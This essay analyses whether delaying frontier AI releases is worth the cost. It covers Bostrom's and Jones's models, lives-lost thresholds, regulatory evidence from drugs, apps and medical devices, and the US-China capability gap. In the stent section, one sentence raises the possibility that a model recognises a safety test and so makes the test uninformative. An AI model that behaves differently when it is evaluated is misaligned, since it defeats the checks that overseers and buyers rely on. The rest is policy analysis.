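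His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

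(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent. This startling number comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. Life expectancy is also a poor guide to what people want. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot, as Bostrom himself says.

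Since the real choice is about when and not whether, his timing model is more useful. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and let safety work reduce that risk at a steady rate *r*. Each person's yearly risk of death is *m*₀ (1/40) before the launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. The best time to wait is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

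or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense only when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths it allows, and if safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

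The model overstates how many people would die during a delay. A yearly risk of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people, or about 205 million, die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only 62 million a year, or about 0.76 per cent of the population, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. With 0.76 per cent in the formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about eleven years, or a little less if one allows for people ageing in the meantime. Bostrom's general point still holds after this change, but his reassurance that the best delays are usually modest is much weaker.

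Bostrom also finds that the best wait is longer if people care less about the distant future or are averse to risk, and generally shorter if they expect a much better life afterwards. His most important change is to let the speed of safety work vary. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have built the dangerous system, when they can study it and use it to help them. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to develop quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

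Bostrom's paper argues against slowing development but for holding back release, at least for a system that powerful, so it is not an argument against all restrictions. He would rather a leading company use up its own lead by delaying release than have a government impose a moratorium, which could be badly designed or hard to end. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

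*Optimal timing for superintelligence* has still drawn criticism. On LessWrong, one critic objected that its life-year calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would quote it loosely to support acceleration. The critic added that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't call the moral stance behind the calculation the correct one, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. On his account, the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, apparently does not want an earlier launch. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

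### Jones on wealth and long life

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks a related question: how big a risk of extinction should a society accept in order to become richer? In the basic model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, using advanced AI for *T* years multiplies everyone's consumption by e^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate. The chance that humanity survives falls to e^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. Society should continue until

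*v* = *g*/*δ*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. It rises as people get richer and have more to lose.

Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. Then *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should use AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should not start, because *g*/*δ* is 5 and *v* is already 6.

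How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of income is worth the same, and society would use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it would stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. At 2 and above, money can improve a life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth isn't worth a large risk of extinction.

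Jones then considers a one-off risk and adds the benefits of medical advances. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting if AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year.

| Risk aversion | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Extra wealth adds less and less to people's well-being as they get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. Years of life gained from better medicine can make up for years lost to a catastrophe in a way that more goods cannot. Opponents of delay therefore have a stronger argument in medical progress, which can justify taking risks with AI, than in economic growth, which is a weak reason unless people are unusually tolerant of risk.

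Even the medical column doesn't measure what is lost by waiting, because Jones compares using AI with never using it. He acknowledges that the best policy may be to delay until safety work has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) has since added pauses to the model. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best for some input values. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would disagree.

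### How much safety does a year have to buy?

A much simpler calculation gives a feel for the sizes involved. About 8.2 billion people are alive. Suppose that delaying a powerful model by a year costs 6 million lives, about a tenth of all the deaths in the world in a year. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than

6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points.

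If the delay leads to 60 million deaths, the figure is about 0.7 percentage points. But the toll would be that high only if the model could prevent nearly every death in the world from the day it was released. Even six million is a generous guess for any one model.

Delay can harm patients, but a catastrophe would kill them too, so the choice is not between sick people today and a speculative danger to somebody else.

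The thresholds look low, but they are not trivial. If one release carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe, as in the earlier example, a year's delay that removes half of it gains 0.1 points. That is enough at 6 million lives and nowhere near enough at 60 million. Other assumptions move the thresholds a long way (all figures are percentage points):

| What changes | Delay costs 6 million lives | Delay costs 60 million lives |
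|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every life counts the same | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Count life-years: 15 lost per death in the delay, 40 per death in a catastrophe | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Extinction also prevents ten times as many future lives | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| The delay has only a one-in-ten chance of reducing risk at all | 0.7 | 7 |

Counting life-years favours delay because most of the people who die in any given year are old. But if Bostrom is right that success would give everyone another 1,400 years, an 80-year-old who dies before then loses as much as a child who does, and the threshold goes back to 0.07.

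Counting future generations favours delay even more strongly. On Bostrom's figures from 2003, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. But a delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might reduce. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

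Opponents of delay should emphasize the last row, because if nobody uses the delay well, 6 million lives are lost for nothing. Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, is optimistic about how people would use the time. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argues that a year's delay gives the world eight billion person-years, and that only a tiny part of that has to be spent on something useful. That is true, but very few of those eight billion people can study a frontier model, and those who can are already working on little else.

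### What users gain, and from which models

Economists have begun to measure what AI is worth to its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers the researchers estimated that the average user would have wanted $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. With more than 115 million adult users by then, the total came to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. The latest estimate, for July 2026, is $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*

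These are large sums for products that most people use for free, and they may be too low, since 12 per cent of users refused even $500. But the questions were hypothetical. The value also varies widely between users, which the average doesn't show. In March, half of all users would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11.

For the argument about delay, though, the important words are "all AI tools". Holding back the newest model takes none of the existing ones away. What a delay costs ordinary users is the difference between the new model and the one they already have, which the surveys don't measure directly. There are hints that it is small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and only about a quarter of the users had a paid subscription. Between March and July the value per user fell slightly, although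 companies kept releasing better models. (People who started using AI in those months may simply have cared less about it.)

If the newest model adds a tenth to the $183 billion, holding it back for three months would cost American users about $4.6 billion. At $10 million per life, a typical American figure that Jones also uses, that is equivalent to about 460 lives. At the rate of 6 million lives a year, a three-month delay would lose 1.5 million lives. Everyday use therefore hardly affects the estimated loss, which depends almost entirely on medicine and science.

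Evidence from workplaces has the same limitation. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart's 2026 testimony to the US Senate, describes trials and surveys that now cover customer support, software, legal analysis, writing and education. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thinks the gains are starting to show in national statistics as of March 2026. All of this evidence comes from models that companies had already released. It shows that AI is useful and that a ban on existing models would be expensive, but we can learn little from it about what is lost by waiting for the next one. The people who lose most from waiting are those with problems that current models can't solve, such as a scientist who needs a model to carry out a long and difficult analysis. A staged release could give these people access first.

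### Would a later model mean a later cure?

Some of the medical benefits don't need a frontier model. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system built only to predict the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists greatly since 2021. Grace suggests that narrow systems like this could do much for medicine and longevity while the development of more general AI slows down. But narrow systems are unlikely to be enough on their own, because reading the literature, choosing experiments and working out why a trial failed are general skills, and general models are improving at them.

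A newly discovered drug candidate must also get through the regulatory process, which typically takes seven to eight years in the United States or Europe, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A candidate found with AlphaFold's help in 2021 that went straight into that process would reach patients in about 2028 or 2029.

A later AI model can delay new drugs even when trials are slow, which critics of the argument against delay often overlook. If the trial process takes eight years whenever it starts, a drug that scientists discover a year later reaches patients a year later. The initial delay disappears only if something else is holding the drug up, such as a backlog of candidates waiting for hospitals to test them. Amodei expects such a backlog, writing that without reform AI "will simply jam or overload this system". In that case, few people would die because a model arrived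 slightly later, and faster trials would save more people than faster AI.

Discoveries sometimes go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but according to Grace, no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness at the time. If Fleming had made his observation a year later, penicillin might have arrived at about the same time.

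So an estimate of 6 million lives lost to a year's delay looks too high for the models of the next year or two. It could be realistic, or even too low, for a system that could do most medical research by itself, if trials and hospitals could keep up. But people also worry most about the dangers of that kind of system.

### Weeks or years

The proposals differ greatly in how long they would delay release. Required external testing before release might take days or weeks. For each delay of definite length, the table shows the reduction in risk, in percentage points, that would justify it.

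| Measure | Length | At 6 million lives a year | At 60 million lives a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model in its research | 14 days | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Anthropic's postponed training run | About 6 weeks | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| The wait Amodei wants the law to require | 60 to 90 days | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| A staged release as slow as GPT-2's | 9 months | 0.05 | 0.5 |
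| The slowdown Amodei hopes for overall | 1 to 2 years | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.7 to 1.5 |

Customers could use the new model during the 14 days or the 60 to 90 days, so these rules delay the next model at most.

Delays add up when they hold back work on later models. If a company must hold every finished model for 90 days before release but keeps training at full speed, the public stays 90 days behind. If it must wait 90 days before each model can help to build the next, the public could be up to a year behind after four generations. A rule that halves the speed of progress puts the public six months behind after one year and a year behind after two. The total delay from pacing can therefore be longer than any single wait, which is how pacing could produce the year or two that Amodei wants.

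Licensing takes as long as the authority takes, and a full pause has no end date unless someone writes one in. Bostrom worries that a short pause could harden into a permanent ban, because people may prefer to put off the launch a little longer each time the day arrives, and those in charge may always be healthy enough to wait. Grace finds it wildly implausible that AI research would stop for ever, but she notes that regulation and public distaste often slow a technology by much more than a year or two. Her examples include vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The United States banned trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

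## Do release controls reduce innovation?

Many opponents of release controls fear that a rule will make a product look unprofitable, so that nobody builds it or finds out what it would have been worth. They fear this loss more than any particular delay, because a delayed model is still released eventually.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is the best-known defender of what he calls permissionless innovation. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies without permission unless there is a concrete threat in the near term, and that the law should deal with specific abuses. R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* contrasts this approach with a precautionary default. In testimony to Congress in 2025, Thierer said that America had let personal computers and the internet be "born free", and that by 2022 its digital economy produced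 more than $4 trillion of output a year and supported 8.9 million jobs. This is weak evidence about the effect of regulation, because the United States also had excellent universities, plenty of venture capital and a huge home market. Thierer gave no estimate of what AI rules would cost.

Thierer would still consider precaution where a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic", he says in R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is not "highly probable", so it would not qualify however bad the catastrophe, although in the earlier calculation a risk of that size could be enough to justify a six-month delay. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about how to treat unlikely disasters, which evidence about innovation cannot settle.

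### How a rule can stop a product

A company that needs permission has to pay for tests, lawyers and paperwork. It earns nothing from the model while it waits, and it may be refused. Suppose it expects to earn *R* from a model over *T* months, after which rivals overtake it, and has to spend *C* to build it. The rule adds a compliance cost *K* and a wait of *t* months, and leaves a chance *q* of approval. The model is then worth building only if

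*q* × *R* × (1 − *t*/*T*) > *C* + *K*.

Suppose a model would cost $70 million to build and earn $100 million during the 12 months it stays competitive, so the company expects a profit of $30 million. A three-month delay cuts revenue by $25 million, compliance costs $5 million, and a 5 per cent chance of refusal lowers expected revenue by almost $4 million more. The company now expects a small loss and drops the project. These figures are invented and can't show how often this happens, but they illustrate how delay can cost a company far more than the paperwork that companies complain about. If every rival has to wait as well, however, the model still gets its 12 competitive months, starting later, and the company recovers most of the $25 million.

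Uncertainty makes this worse, because investors who can't estimate *q* or *t* may put their money elsewhere. The government can create that uncertainty without passing a statute. After it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to an "escalation of government intervention", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). A clear licensing law might well have been easier to plan around.

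Delays hurt small companies most, since they have less money to keep operating while they wait. Delays also affect firms that build products with frontier models. A three-person company building a tool for veterinarians may never have to file a form, but it can't test an idea that requires an unreleased model.

### New drugs after 1962

The classic evidence comes from medicine. Since 1938, American drug companies had needed to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required proof that it worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and removed the time limit on its decisions. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas per year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 per year from 1963 to 1970.

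The economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much of the fall was due to the law. He fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He also noted that American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British companies in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

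Peltzman thought most of the missing drugs would have been useful. Sales of new drugs had held up well as doctors gained experience with them, both before and after the law, which suggests that few were ineffective. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect as the law, and estimated the net loss to patients as equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the law saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs and cost $350 million to $450 million.

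The FDA replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which Peltzman's model already allowed for. It also said that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. This second objection is serious because, if it is right, the law mostly kept out minor variations. Peltzman answered that the FDA's definition of "important" was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant shift.

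Peltzman's model also rests on only 15 yearly observations. The British comparison implies a fall of 54 per cent, somewhat less than the model does, though Peltzman argued that it understates the effect because British firms also developed drugs for the American market. His comparison of the law with a quota is too harsh. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classified 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as unproven, ineffective or poor value, but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. That difference could be chance, but it is weak evidence that the FDA was screening out some of the worse drugs. The law probably did cut the number of new drugs substantially, but how much patients lost is much less certain, and the 1973 paper leaves out safety altogether.

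### The mistake that nobody sees

A regulator can approve something harmful or block something useful, and the victims of the first mistake are easier to see. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, held it up for lack of testing. President Kennedy gave her a medal. When a regulator blocks a useful drug, the people it would have helped usually don't know they were harmed, because they have never heard of the drug.

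This gives officials a reason to be too cautious. David Seidman quotes FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt, who could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, although hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. When Peltzman appeared before a Senate subcommittee in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that he name one important drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman refused because his estimate depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed, and Nelson replied that he therefore had no case.

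Some of the missing drugs could be identified. According to the Cato Institute, no new drug for high blood pressure won American approval between 1963 and 1973, although new ones kept appearing in Britain. FDA staff told Seidman that one official with power over heart drugs had distrusted everything the companies said and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972. Its managers then noticed the problem and sped up the process, so at least part of the damage came from how people ran the system rather than from the law itself.

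The harm from delayed drugs is easy to exaggerate because nobody can count the victims. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes an article that calls the 1962 drug law a second tragedy, worse than the original thalidomide disaster, that has caused deaths for six decades. Peltzman was more cautious. Seidman reports that he thought the safest conclusion was that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor delayed any extraordinary advance.

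A government tester of AI models would have the FDA's incentive to delay, at least after the first disaster. A company deciding about its own model has the opposite incentive, because it loses sales by waiting. A withheld frontier model is also much more visible than an undeveloped drug, because it has a name, test scores and impatient customers. Public pressure can then favour speed, as it did with Covid vaccines, whose accelerated approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" according to *Peltzman Revisited*. But the public still can't see what other people would have built with the model.

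### Apps after the European privacy law

The closest thing to evidence here comes from phone apps. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, required developers to get consent for using personal data and to protect it, with large fines if they didn't. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 per cent. They estimated, using a model of what users choose, that in the long run users would lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

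The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell almost as steeply as the total. This suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, since otherwise they would have dropped the weak ideas and kept the good ones. When success is that hard to predict, whether in apps or in AI, a rule that halves the number of attempts also removes nearly half of the successes.

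It is unclear whether the GDPR caused the fall, because Janßen and colleagues admit that they have no control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42 per cent of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 38 to 50 per cent in six countries outside the EU. They take this to mean that the law affected developers everywhere, but something else could equally have driven apps out.

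Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think the drop happened because Google was clearing old and low-quality apps from its store for the first time in ten years. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day almost two months before the law took effect, and Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no comparable drop. This evidence is a convincing objection to the headline figure of a third.

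Google's clear-out is a less convincing explanation for the fall in new apps, because they fell by about half on Apple's store too. A maturing market might explain both. The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Self-reports may exaggerate the effect, but the survey also left out developers who had given up entirely. The GDPR probably prevented a good many apps, though far fewer than the headline figure suggests.

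### When testing helps a market

Medical devices offer better evidence than drugs, because the FDA has changed the rules for some types of device but not others. Rogers (2025) compared the two groups in *Regulating the Innovators*. When the FDA moved a device type from its strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and submissions rose by 140 to 315 per cent relative to similar devices, and the number of new entrants rose sevenfold. Small and inexperienced firms responded most. Serious accidents did not rise significantly.

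This is probably the strongest evidence for Thierer's side. However, all these devices were already well established, and the FDA relaxed the rules because experience had made the risks clearer. Rogers calls review before sale a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking inventions. A new frontier model looks more like such an invention than like a soft contact lens, although a minor update to an old model doesn't.

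Strict testing can even help an industry. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a blocked artery. Between 2004 and 2013, the period they studied, Europe required proof that a stent was safe, while the United States also required proof that it worked, usually from a large trial.

| | United States | Europe |
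|---|---|---|
| Stents an average doctor could choose from | 11 | 39 |
| Share with a published clinical trial | 85% (FDA-approved stents) | 20% (stents sold only in Europe) |
| Average number of patients in a published trial | 1,313 | 280 |

Stents sold in both markets also reached Europe ten months before they reached America. But most of Europe's extra choice was worth little, since the 81 per cent of European products that never reached America made up only 23 per cent of the stents used in Europe. While a stent was going through an American trial, European doctors gradually used it more, and their use of it became steadier. Stents outside the trials showed neither pattern. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town infer that doctors were learning from the trials. They estimate that the American rules were close to the best balance between information and access, and that the market would have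 shrunk considerably with no testing at all.

A hospital or a bank may hesitate to use an AI model for the same reason that a doctor hesitates to use an unproven stent. Even Lorica, who is wary of new rules, thinks that credible independent assessments could help companies compare models and insurers judge the risk. But a test is useful only if buyers learn something from it, as they do from a trial of 1,313 patients but may not from a safety test that the model can recognise. Grennan and Town themselves urge care in applying their result to other products, in a summary for the LSE.

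### What has happened with AI so far

AI companies have already held products back because of regulation, mostly in Europe:

| Product | What happened | Rules involved |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States | Data protection |
| Baidu's ERNIE Bot | Waited about six months in 2023 for release in China | Security assessment before release |
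| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that handle images | Licence of September 2024 excluded companies based in the EU | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in March 2025, five months after the United States | Competition law |

The fear of delay is realistic. But none of the three European cases involved a rule about catastrophic risk, and the companies chose to hold back their releases, perhaps partly to put pressure on the EU. The Llama case is the most worrying for innovation because it stopped European firms from building on the model at all, while the other two delayed users' access by a few months.

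China is the only one of these cases with approval before release. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports the delay to ERNIE Bot, but also reports that most leading Chinese models were later approved within weeks, once companies knew what documents to provide. By March 2025, 346 AI services had completed registration. An approval system can evidently coexist with many new products, though nobody knows how many there would have been without it, and China's system largely regulates content.

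The newer frontier-model laws are milder. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and its full requirements apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year. Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on those trained with the most computing power. Reliable figures for what either law costs are hard to find, and both are too new for a twenty-year record like Peltzman's. Anthropic, which is covered by SB 53, still went public in November, but that is little evidence about the effects of licensing, because a law that only requires disclosure doesn't make anyone wait.

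### Is the choice a false one?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that people blame regulation too readily for Europe's weakness in technology. In Abiri's summary, she blames Europe's shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets far more. The timing supports her, since Google, Amazon and Facebook had become giants well before the GDPR. She accepts that digital regulation has real costs, especially for smaller firms.

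Her argument is a good answer to the claim that rules destroyed Europe's technology industry. It doesn't show that a further rule would be harmless, because a country can have both bad bankruptcy law and bad AI law.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds innovation up. One of his main examples is the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which firms test new products under supervision. Authorisation took 40 per cent less time than usual, and participants raised 15 per cent more money. But the sandbox made an existing licensing system easier to get through, so it doesn't show that requiring a licence is better than not requiring one. His environmental examples also differ from release controls. The Californian mandate that helped Tesla, for instance, created demand for a new kind of car, while a rule that holds back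 a model creates demand mainly for safety testing.

### From drug firms to AI companies

Neither the drug study nor the stent study covers a market without a safety check. In Peltzman's more productive years, with about 40 new drugs annually, the FDA could already refuse a drug as unsafe, but had at most 180 days to do so. Europe also required stents to be safe. The two studies therefore measure the effect of demanding more proof, especially proof that a product works. Most proposals for frontier AI would check only for danger, so the drug evidence is a much stronger argument against slow, open-ended approval than against a safety check with a deadline.

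Rogers studied what happened when the FDA stopped reviewing some low-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing, before sale. It moved them to its lightest class, which generally requires a company only to register its facility. The number of new firms entering rose by 72 per cent, and serious accidents fell. Rogers thinks accidents fell partly because manufacturers lost a legal defence that came with FDA clearance, and so had more to fear from lawsuits. This is evidence against review, but it comes from simple products whose faults were already well understood.

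The evidence about small firms applies poorly to frontier developers. Rogers found the largest gains among inexperienced companies, but very few of these could afford the computing needed to train a frontier model, whatever the rules. Safety tests add little to that cost, and thresholds like California's exempt companies that don't train such models.

Thresholds do not, however, help the small firms that build on a large model. For them, the length and type of the restriction matter most. If approval takes three months, they can keep using the previous model and try their new ideas a little later. Restricted access could shut them out for years. The people who vet customers will favour established companies with a clear purpose, but the app data suggest that nobody is good at predicting where successes will come from. Limits on open weights also rule out any experiment that alters the model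 itself.

Speed matters more in AI than in medicine. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, from Smith School of Business, describes research by Ariel Stern which found that new types of medical device spend about 34 per cent longer in review than the first product to follow them, and that this extra time uses up 16 to 21 per cent of the period in which the pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. As a result, smaller firms are less likely to go first. A frontier model may lead for only a few months, so a three-month review that applied to one company and not its rivals could use up most of its lead. The same review would do each company much less harm if it applied to all of them, but only if it also covered competitors abroad.

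## Would a slower United States lose its lead to China?

American law can't make Chinese companies wait while American companies do. Politicians who oppose slowing AI down probably use this argument more than any other. On 13 September 2026, the weekend of Amodei's first essay on pacing, reporters in Ireland asked Trump about the idea. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins".

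David Sacks warned in June that an "FDA for AI" could lose America the race, because it was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) and cost about 40 per cent less. The next day Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with ideas such as the pre-approval of models, and that "this is how you lose the AI race", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

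Within about a week, Sacks had changed his tone. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reports that after government testers found K3 well behind American models at hacking, he wrote that the panic over Kimi should stop, that the gap was even larger if one counted unreleased models, and that Trump's light regulation was working. Both posts could be right, but if a small lead and a comfortable one are equally good reasons not to regulate, it is unclear what size of lead would change his mind.

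In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that China is closing the gap, but not because America has too much AI regulation. He is surely right about the past, because the United States had only a voluntary review framework and no licensing law when K3 came out, so American rules can't explain much of Moonshot's progress. Sacks could still be right about the effect of rules that Congress has yet to pass.

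Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The United States and China are in a race in which it matters a great deal who is ahead.
2. The American lead is short.
3. The proposed restriction would use up a large part of it.
4. China would not slow down as well.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than the danger that the restriction removes.

A critic has to defeat only one of these, but which one is weakest depends on the restriction.

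### How long is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score per model and measures how far Chinese models trail American ones. Since 2023 every model at the frontier has been American. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives a fuller account of its method. In April CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Its statistical model, borrowed from psychology, treats an AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

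1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five fields. DeepSeek V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model looked only two months behind, so the choice of tests accounts for a difference of about six months. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and kept two of them private, which makes it hard for developers to train for those two.

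Newspapers often give the gap between the best American and Chinese models as a percentage, which makes it look small because scores bunch together on benchmarks that good models have nearly mastered. The gap was 2.7 per cent in Stanford's AI Index for 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), and about 3 per cent in October, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 by 96 to 90 per cent on a set of science questions, but by 78 to 44 per cent on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite programs in another language.

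Kimi K3 seemed to shorten the lead a lot. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts thought it could narrow the gap to weeks. The newsletter Interconnects guessed three to five months, down from six to nine. The hacking tests that reassured Sacks suggest a larger gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, against 28.5 for the best American models. When K3 had to write exploits for 41 software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, which the best models did about 20 times. These tests were preliminary and covered only hacking, so K3 may be close to the frontier in web design and far from it elsewhere.

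The British institute had earlier compared two other Chinese models with American ones on 70 narrow hacking tests. It found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to results quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). The latest forecast is that the gap could widen. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

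| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | American and Chinese models, on many benchmarks | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Closed models and open-weight models of any country | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, in Clark | July 2026 | Two Chinese models and American ones, in hacking | 4 to 7 months |
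| Interconnects | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, by overall judgement | 3 to 5 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Chinese and American models (forecast) | Up to 9 months |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because of how they are calculated. The pseudonymous scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Suppose a Chinese model comes out in September and scores between American models from January and May. It is eight months behind if compared with the January model and four if compared with the May model. Fitting smooth lines gives a number in between.

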